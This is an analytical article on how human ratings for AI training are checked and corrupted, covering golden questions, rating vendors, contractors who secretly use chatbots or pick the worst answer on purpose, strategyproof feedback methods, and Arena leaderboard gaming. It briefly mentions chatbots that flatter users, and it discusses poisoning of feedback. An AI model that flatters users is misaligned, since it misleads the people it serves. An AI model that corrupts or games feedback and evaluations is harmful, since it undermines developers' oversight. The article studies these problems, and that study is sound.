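Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying. In one, raters get a fixed bonus if they pass enough checks. In the other, their pay rises with each check they pass. People generally dislike uncertain pay, so a company that relies on noisy checks has to offer more. With n checks, the resulting loss, compared with a company that could see effort directly, shrinks in proportion to

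1 / √(n log n) for a bonus, and 1 / n for pay that rises steadily

Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to 25% of its former size under steady pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. The formulas describe how the loss shrinks when there are many checks, so they don't prove that steady pay is better at any particular number. Liu and colleagues did not test either scheme on paid raters.

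### Golden questions

A golden question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with the others to check whether a rater is working carefully. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines how to choose these questions and why a bonus for passing them works less well than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

Adding questions to an ordinary test quickly makes wrong results rare, but raters who know about the bonus change their behaviour. Suppose every golden question has a certain answer and the pass mark is 90%. A rater who guesses on a fifth of tasks will get half of those guesses right and score 90% on average. On a very long test, a rater who guesses slightly less often is almost sure to pass and gains nothing from trying harder. If the company raises the pass mark, a careful rater may miss the bonus because of a few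 slips.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a golden question should look like a normal task and have an answer that is certain. To find candidates, they run a reward model over unrated comparisons and pick the ones where it is most confident. They suggest that experts then review these candidates. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

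An experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared realistic golden questions with a common kind of attention check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, it measured the gap in accuracy on the remaining tasks between participants who got every check right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the golden questions. Obvious attention checks mainly catch people who aren't reading, but realistic ones can also catch people who read without thinking.

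Choosing golden questions with a reward model can build the model's biases into the quality check, a drawback the experiment couldn't reveal. If the model scores one answer much higher because it is longer, the longer answer will count as "right", and raters who share that bias will pass. Expert review could remove such questions. Golden questions also have to be easy enough that people agree on the answer, so a rater can pass them all and still guess on difficult tasks, which may be the ones that matter most among Gemini's medical questions.

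Golden questions also need to be replaced regularly. Liu and colleagues recommend using at least a few tens of them and cite earlier research on how raters can defeat a system that has too few.

### What changes when a vendor does the checking

Both papers model a company that deals directly with its raters. Google's raters worked for GlobalLogic or for a subcontractor, which added at least one more party whose effort Google couldn't fully see. Neither paper analyses that arrangement, but we can infer how the same reasoning applies.

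Suppose a vendor finds a careless rating before delivery, and replacing it would cost $2. If the developer rechecks 5% of the ratings and recognises every bad one it rechecks, the vendor saves money by replacing the rating only if it expects to lose more than $40 for each bad rating the developer finds. If the developer rechecks nothing, the vendor has no immediate financial reason to replace it. Honest vendors may do so anyway, and a large contract gives even a dishonest vendor a reason to protect its reputation, but only if the developer is able to notice bad ratings.

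How strictly a vendor checks work also depends on who pays for rejected work. A vendor that has already paid the rater has a reason to be lenient, because it loses money on whatever it rejects. If it can refuse to pay, it loses little by rejecting work, and the rater loses pay when the vendor wrongly rejects something. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. Managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average instead of pursuing an appeal. When the developer pays by the hour regardless of quality, the vendor earns more by accepting slow, poor work than by rejecting it, unless the developer complains.

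Vendors can know a lot about raters that developers don't. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale had labelled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". A vendor that sees a person's work on several projects can spot a cheat sooner than any single customer could. Vendors can hide faults in ratings, but they can also give developers better ratings if they remove the bad work or pass the labels on with the data.

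A developer could protect itself by adding its own golden questions to the tasks and keeping the answers from the vendor. It could also ask the vendor for the time spent on each task, a code identifying each rater, the number of failed checks and any note that a rater lacked expertise. With those records, Google could check whether ratings done in under five minutes were less accurate, or whether one subcontractor's raters did worse than another's. An audit against a supplier code of conduct can find unlawful treatment of workers, but it doesn't measure how accurate their ratings are.

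### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to work on advanced AI. Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, were both Scale customers. The stake had no voting rights, according to R&D World, but customers still worried that Meta might learn about their work.

Five unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). One of them said Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Elon Musk's xAI also planned to stop using Scale.

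OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision days after the investment. But a spokesperson said the company had already been reducing its use of Scale because it needed more specialised expertise, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief had signalled that it would keep working with Scale.

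The worry about secrets was reasonable whether or not Meta ever looked, because a company's rating tasks reveal what it wants its next model to do better. The exposed Scale files that TechRepublic describes included details of at least ten xAI projects, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation, and some files still carried Google's branding. Poor security, rather than Meta's investment, exposed them, but the files show what a vendor's owner could learn.

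A conflict of interest could also affect the ratings, since Meta would gain if Scale gave less attention to work for Meta's rivals. None of these reports contains evidence that this happened. But developers that left Scale risked losing raters who had learned their guidelines.

By May 2026, Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, was presenting Scale as a company that also builds and deploys AI systems. He wrote in a memo to its more than 1,300 employees that reliability "depends on human intelligence", Axios reports in *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026). A vendor that helped to build a system and also supplied the people who judged it could have another conflict of interest.

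Telling raters less can protect developers' secrets, but it can also make the ratings worse. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that the raters had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is meant for a doctor or a patient has to guess what a good answer looks like.

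## OpenAI's contractors: AI-written ratings and sabotage

Golden questions can catch raters who guess, but a rater who asks a chatbot for the answer will usually pass. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. It also interviewed a rater who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose.

### Project Lily

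The first of two reports, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, often in full, and then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. According to internal documents, they are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as if it were human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

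These contractors aren't the ones being flattered, so they may reward flattery less than the users whose thumbs-up clicks helped to train GPT-4o, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture implies. A stranger reading about the man who skipped his sister's wedding may notice that the chatbot never asked for her side. A contractor who reads the whole conversation can also see a chatbot gradually giving in to the user, but can't see what the user did afterwards.

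OpenAI's published documents don't make clear how much the company still relies on human raters, but the leaked documents suggest that it relies on them heavily. One that Cox obtained for the second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), indicates that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors.

### Mercor and its workers

Two of the contractors in the second report worked for Mercor, a company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology firms. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. This history appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

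The article follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took work from Mercor after AI had automated much of her field. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. For her first project, she wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed rubrics for judging other answers. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for.

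Katya liked the work and thought it paid well, but the project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. Mercor then offered her a job scoring real users' conversations with a chatbot. It was a Sunday evening, and the introductory session began in 45 minutes. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A rater who expects a project to end suddenly has good reason to finish as many tasks as possible, and a chatbot can speed up the work. Nothing in the article suggests that Katya used one.

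### The dismissals

Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. Mercor's statement doesn't cover work that person has already delivered. If those ratings stay in the training data, removing the person only prevents them from adding more.

Some contractors review other contractors' submissions and look for signs of AI use. Their written instructions ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate a comment or correct its grammar. They have to base their judgment on the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they may not tell the contractor what made them suspicious.

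The ban on detectors is sensible. If one submission in ten were AI-written, and a detector caught 80% of these but also flagged 5% of the honest ones, then out of 1,000 submissions it would flag 80 AI-written ones and 45 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

Human reviewers may do no better, however. One contractor described colleagues posting examples in a chat channel and asking whether AI had written them. Others usually said yes, but they couldn't check, and people probably post only examples that already look suspicious. Contractors who don't know why they were accused will also struggle to defend themselves. Mercor could be dismissing some honest raters and failing to catch some who use AI.

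The accounts come from very few people. For the dismissals story, Cox interviewed three contractors and saw internal documents. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and supplied what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The Project Lily report relied on documents and conversations with one person who works on the prompts. A contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to establish a rate. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

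### When the human check is another model

When a rater pastes a conversation into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the developer loses the independent check on its model that it believes it is paying for. The rating comes from a second model, or even from the model being rated. Cox warns of "model collapse", in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text. That danger applies to ideal answers like the ones Katya wrote. A chatbot's rating passed off as a human's can do different damage by hiding a fault that the developer was paying someone to find.

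The usual quality measures can improve when this happens. Suppose that raters agree with one another 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's labelers did, and that a chatbot agrees with them at the same rate. Half the raters then start secretly copying its verdicts, which never vary. Two raters picked at random will both be copying it a quarter of the time, and will then always agree. Overall agreement becomes

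0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.726 = 79.5%

Cohen's kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.59, and the developer may conclude that its raters have become more careful. Extra raters don't necessarily help, because when three people vote on an answer and two have copied their votes from the same chatbot, the third can't change the result.

A chatbot's verdict may be more accurate than a hurried rater's, and developers openly use LLM judges and AI assistants for raters. But when raters use chatbots secretly, the developer pays for human judgment without knowing which model it is getting instead, and it can't measure that model's errors or send doubtful cases to people, as it could with a model it chose.

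Developers also use human ratings to check LLM judges. If a model similar to the judge wrote the "human" ratings, the judge will appear accurate even where both models make the same mistake.

AI-written rubrics could matter more than AI-written ratings, because a rubric affects every answer that a developer later scores with it, while a careless rating affects only one answer or one pair. 凤凰网 reports that developers have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in fields where no program can test the result. A contractor who lets a chatbot write a rubric for financial analysis, for example, passes off the chatbot's idea of good work as a professional's.

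A chatbot might be a particularly poor substitute for the rater on Project Lily. Current chatbots tend to flatter people, and a model that flatters may fail to detect flattery in another model's reply. This is a guess, since a model can be better at detecting a fault than at avoiding it. Pasting a user's conversation into an outside chatbot also puts the user's privacy at risk, because it sends any personal details left in the conversation to another company. Neither of Cox's reports describes a contractor doing this.

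### How many people use AI for this work

The best-known early estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text. They warned that the figure might not apply to tasks that suit language models less well.

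A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so cut that share roughly in half. A ban like Mercor's would therefore probably reduce AI use without ending it, although Mercor's workers have more to lose than someone doing a single small task.

More recent figures are similar. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. It also reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, that ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Among those with more than five years' experience,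 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them.

Of these 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. Yet six left suspected AI responses in their data and treated them like any others. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of data. Nine of the people who completed their survey reported using AI to fill in parts of it.

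The evidence about people who train leading models comes from journalism. A *New Scientist* investigation found that many of them used chatbots to do their tasks, against company rules, according to a summary in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026).

Prolific's own study concluded that AI chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But the study used participants whose earlier answers Prolific had judged reliable, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary pool of participants. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that chatbots could pass as survey respondents, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. He also said that outsiders can't verify the study because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection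 tool.

None of these figures measures how often raters use AI to choose between two answers. The rate could be lower, because clicking takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so a chatbot saves less time. It would also be harder to measure, because a click leaves no text to examine. OpenAI could get some evidence from golden questions that leading chatbots get wrong but a qualified person gets right. A rater who repeatedly made the chatbots' mistakes would be worth investigating.

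### One rater among hundreds

The rater who picked bad answers on purpose was a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. They either chose at random without reading the answers or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, but Slashdot quotes them as adding, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". Cox doesn't establish that any of the sabotage took place on an OpenAI project.

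A calculation supports the contractor's doubt. The table shows the share of votes the better of two answers would get if honest raters chose it 75% of the time and the other raters either guessed or always picked the worse one.

| Share of raters who are not honest | They choose at random | They always choose the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 in 300 | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 72.5% | 67.5% |
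| 1 in 3 | 66.7% | 50% |

One saboteur in 300 barely changes the result. A rater who always chooses the worse answer does three times as much damage as one who chooses at random, but a third of the raters would have to be saboteurs to produce a tie. Far fewer are needed when honest raters are almost evenly split. If honest raters prefer the better answer only 55% of the time, saboteurs can reverse the outcome when they make up just over 9% of all raters.

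The table assumes that everyone votes on the same kind of question. Many preference datasets have only one rating for each comparison, so a bad rating can be offset only by what the reward model learns from other people's ratings of similar answers. There may be few of these on a specialised subject. If three people rate answers about a rare disease, one contractor supplies a third of the evidence. Safety tests are even more vulnerable, because a single false "harmless" rating can hide the one dangerous reply the developer was looking for.

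A saboteur who always picks the worst answer is easier to deal with than one who picks at random. He would fail nearly every golden question, and a developer that identified him could reverse his choices and learn as much from them as from a careful rater's. Random choices contain no information to recover. A contractor who switches between the two strategies, as this one did, is harder to correct for.

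Researchers also study deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of the feedback to change a model's behaviour.

### Raters who want a different result

A rater may also want to steer the model. Someone with strong political views might misreport which of two answers is better because they want the model to favour their side. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine when this pays. They call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. In symbols, for every rater i and every false report,

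J_i(honest report, others' reports) ≥ J_i(false report, others' reports)

J_i is the average benefit that rater i gets from the trained model, measured by that rater's true values. An honest rater makes choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula with those true values, while a strategic rater uses invented values in the same formula.

One of their examples has two raters and two answers. The labels here are illustrative. Rater 1 cares only about directness, and rater 2 cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for directness and 0 for warmth. The training method learns each rater's values separately and picks the answer with the higher average benefit.

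| Answer | Benefit to rater 1 | Benefit to rater 2 | True average | Average after rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, answer A wins. Rater 1 can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as he likes directness. A then appears to be worth nothing to him (0.5 − 0.5), so its average falls to 0.25 and B wins. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

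Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, reduce the average benefit almost to zero even when a nearly ideal model is available. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. For example, suppose nine of ten raters give accuracy a weight of 1, and the tenth, who wants inaccurate answers, gives it −1. An accurate answer then has an average benefit of 0.8, while an inaccurate answer with a table has a benefit of 0, because nobody cares about tables. If the tenth rater pretends to give tables a weight of 9, the inaccurate answer's apparent average rises to 0.9, and it is chosen over the accurate one.

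In principle, the tenth rater can fake so strong a preference just by picking the answer with a table practically every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who gives tables a weight of 1 picks the answer with a table 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. Someone who gives them a weight of 9 picks it 99.99% of the time.

This result and the contractor's belief that one rater hardly matters concern different methods, so the result doesn't refute the belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results for methods that model each rater's values separately to respect differences between people. If the developer pools all the votes in one reward model, the tenth rater has only a tenth of the votes, and the accurate answer still wins with about 66% (0.9 × 73%). Pooling doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in their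 work on the Borda count, but it limits what one person among hundreds can achieve.

### What it costs to rule out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method with k raters can end up delivering no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, no matter how many ratings it collects. That is a tenth for ten raters and a third of one percent for 300.

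The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. In the form used here, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. If training follows one rater, the other k − 1 may get nothing. If it considers only two possible behaviours, both may be useless to everyone. These are worst cases, and real raters would usually agree more.

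To avoid this cost, the researchers add an assumption. They suppose that training can adjust each quality of the model's answers independently, for example by making them warmer without making them less direct. Their method then has four steps:

- estimate from each rater's choices how much weight that rater gives to each quality
- work out a margin of error around each estimate
- take the median weight for each quality, allowing for those margins
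- train the model that does best under the least favourable of the medians that remain possible

Using the median discourages raters from lying. Suppose five raters give flattery weights of −2, −1.5, −1, 0 and 1. The average is −0.7 and the median is −1. If the rater who likes flattery claims a weight of 6, the average rises to 0.3 and the model learns to flatter, but the median stays at −1. He could move the median only by pretending to hate flattery, which would lower it to −1.5 and leave him worse off.

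The protection is approximate because the weights are estimates. The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour, the gap between the trained model and the best one is at most about

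√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to do four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of comparisons goes up eightfold. That would be hard to manage with thousands of contractors, since some of their projects end after a few days. The developer also needs to know which ratings came from the same person, and a vendor may not share that information.

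The guarantee also wouldn't stop the contractor in Cox's report. A strategyproof method gives raters a reason to state honestly what they want from the model, but a saboteur can honestly want a worse model, and someone who chooses at random isn't following a strategy. The median limits how far one hostile rater can push the result, but it also limits a lone rater who is right, such as the one person in five who looked up the tax rule. If most raters copied their ratings from the same chatbot, the median will be the chatbot's rating.

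## Arena: a public voting site that sells ratings to developers

Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects ratings from the public instead of from contractors. Anyone can visit the site, type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Like ChatGPT's users, voters judge answers to their own questions, but they compare two answers without knowing which company's model wrote which. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking and sells more detailed results to the companies it ranks.

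### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one score for each model where a reward model has one for each answer. This makes it possible to compare two models that never met, through the opponents they share. On the scale that Arena uses, borrowed from chess ratings,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

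where S_A and S_B are the two scores. A lead of 10 points predicts a win rate of 51.4%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%.

Arena's ranking measures what its visitors like in answers to their own prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited data on two million comparisons and found that the prompts were unrepresentative of what people want from AI. The site's users were disproportionately software developers, and it accepted no prompt longer than 12,000 characters. One published set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. People who want a particular model to do well can also manipulate the votes.

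### From student project to company

Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in spring 2025 and raised $100 million in May. In September 2025, Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for AI developers and other businesses. Customers get an analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback to check the numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

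By that January funding round, the service was earning at a rate of $30 million a year. In June 2026, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that the rate had passed $100 million. He also reported totals of 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) counts just over 10 million side-by-side votes, so the 82 million may include other kinds of feedback.

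In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena with a score of 1,417. But that score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

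The voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but nobody could get that model. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and Arena changed its rules. Under the version in force in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has tested the public version.

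### Private tests and selective disclosure

Meta had tried many versions before that one. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 unnamed Meta variants on Arena's main site and another 16 on its leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten on the main site. The researchers found none from academic labs.

Arena let developers test several variants of a model at once, see their scores in private and release whichever they liked. Only the released model's score became public. Singh and colleagues call this selective disclosure and describe it as an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies.

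Arena rejected both parts of that description. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

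Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclose this. They also report that Cohere did not learn that other developers were testing several variants until it asked Arena why its own model appeared so rarely, and that it had tested no variants privately before 2025. Even if the rule was the same for everyone, it could help only the developers who knew how to use it. Pre-release testing was also common. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 such tests, compared with about 400 tests of public models.

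### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each receives 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents. Their win rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point equals about seven Arena points, so the scores will have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or about 15 points.

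The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of variants and votes. It shows how many points too high the best score is, on average.

| Equally good variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

A 15-point gap in ratings reflects a trivial difference in quality, since it predicts a win rate of just over 52%, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers in between.

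Arena correctly replied that the two scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its best score is taking advantage of this kind of chance. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. A gap that wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one of them.

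The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect, and the paper's simulation does little to settle the disagreement. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 in another. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. Arena correctly objected that the result depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

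Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that the gain disappears as people vote on the released model, because those votes weren't used to select it. If Arena pooled 1,200 old votes with 2,000 new ones, an error of 15 points would shrink to about 6, and after 10,000 new votes it would be less than 2. But by then the developer may have advertised the first score, as Meta did with Maverick.

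Variants also differ in how much people like them. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the best of ten would score about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. Arena considers picking out the best variant a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. Whether this is a benefit depends on what voters reward. A company that tries 27 variants and keeps the winner is optimising for Arena's voters even if it never trains on their votes. If they like chatty answers, it will tend to pick a chatty model.

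### Who gets the data

Developers whose models appear on Arena also see what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. These estimates are based on how often each developer's models took part in comparisons. Two models answer every prompt, so two companies can receive the same prompt.

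Private variants increased the share of Arena's prompts that a developer collected. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models, because its own statistics put them at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Arena counted open-weight models such as Llama as open, while the paper put them in a separate category. The paper's two categories add up to 38.6%.

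Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model to test how useful Arena data was. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, and all three copies trained for the same number of steps. Each copy answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test built by Arena from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

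| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's "112%" gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training seems to have made the model better at Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

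Repetition probably helped, because a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the prompts that will test its model the next month. Of the prompts that users submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Arena answered that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes, so it couldn't support a claim about the live ranking. The paper had noted that ArenaHard's ranking of models correlated 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data, so the 112% doesn't establish a gain on the leaderboard.

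More direct evidence came in October 2026, when Arena reported that it had trained image generators on five million of its users' votes, combined with rewards based on rubrics. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live image ranking, which is decided by human voters. The rubrics may explain part of the rise, and the result may not hold for text models. Still, it suggests that access to Arena's votes can greatly help a company rank highly on Arena.

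### Models that drop out

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

Retiring old models leaves more votes for new ones, but it can distort the ranking when users' questions change. In the researchers' simulation, model B beats model D on 90% of prompts of one kind and 20% of prompts of another. With an equal mix, B would win 55% of the time. If D retires while users are mostly asking the first kind of question, B's rating continues to reflect beating D almost every time. Retiring D halfway through the simulation changed the order of the four models in the ranking.

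Arena now reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias their scores. This can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how D would have done on questions it never received.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models and to state openly that every developer could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The next table compares the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with Arena's rules a year later.

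| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private variants' scores and can withdraw a variant early. They can't stop a test of a public model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
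| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The 2026 rule on preliminary scores is stricter in one respect than the one Arena promised. It applies to any model a developer tested anonymously before release, not only to those from a group of more than ten. It requires "enough" new votes but gives no number.

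Arena therefore still lets developers choose which scores to disclose, and relies on new votes to correct a selected score. This corrects reasonably well for luck, but it doesn't address developers using private tests to learn what voters like. Arena gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. The rules also require only 20% of comparisons to be between two public models, so as many as 80% could include an unreleased one.

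### Correcting for style

Arena's voters can be swayed by length and formatting, like the paid raters in earlier experiments. In August 2024, Arena introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences between the two answers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

P is the chance that A wins, and r_A and r_B are the models' scores before Arena converts them to its own scale. Each z measures how the answers differ in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Arena estimates each γ, the effect of that feature on voters, from the votes. It then ranks the models by r alone.

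Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival, always with longer answers, and the estimated effect of the extra length is 0.25. Correcting for length reduces the model's lead from 70 points to 27, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% between answers of equal length.

Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

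Like other length corrections, this one can penalise useful detail. It also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. When Arena applied it to Meta's experimental Maverick, the model fell only from second to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. The two versions may have differed in substance too, but the correction counts features such as headings and doesn't adjust for an enthusiastic tone.

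In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that also takes account of whether answers are true, using labels for more than two million factual claims. By default, the labels count for 25% of the result and votes for 75%. Arena says that an unfactual model will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", but that depends on how far ahead the model is with voters. In a simple weighted average of two models' results, a model that wins 60% of the votes but only 30% of the factual comparisons still comes out ahead, with 52.5%. It would have to lose more than 80% of the factual comparisons to fall behind.

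### The Alignment Index

Voting on two answers works less well for agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, because a user may never find out what the agent did. In a sample of 128,244 agent sessions on the site, Arena found that 75.6% used at least one tool, such as a web search.

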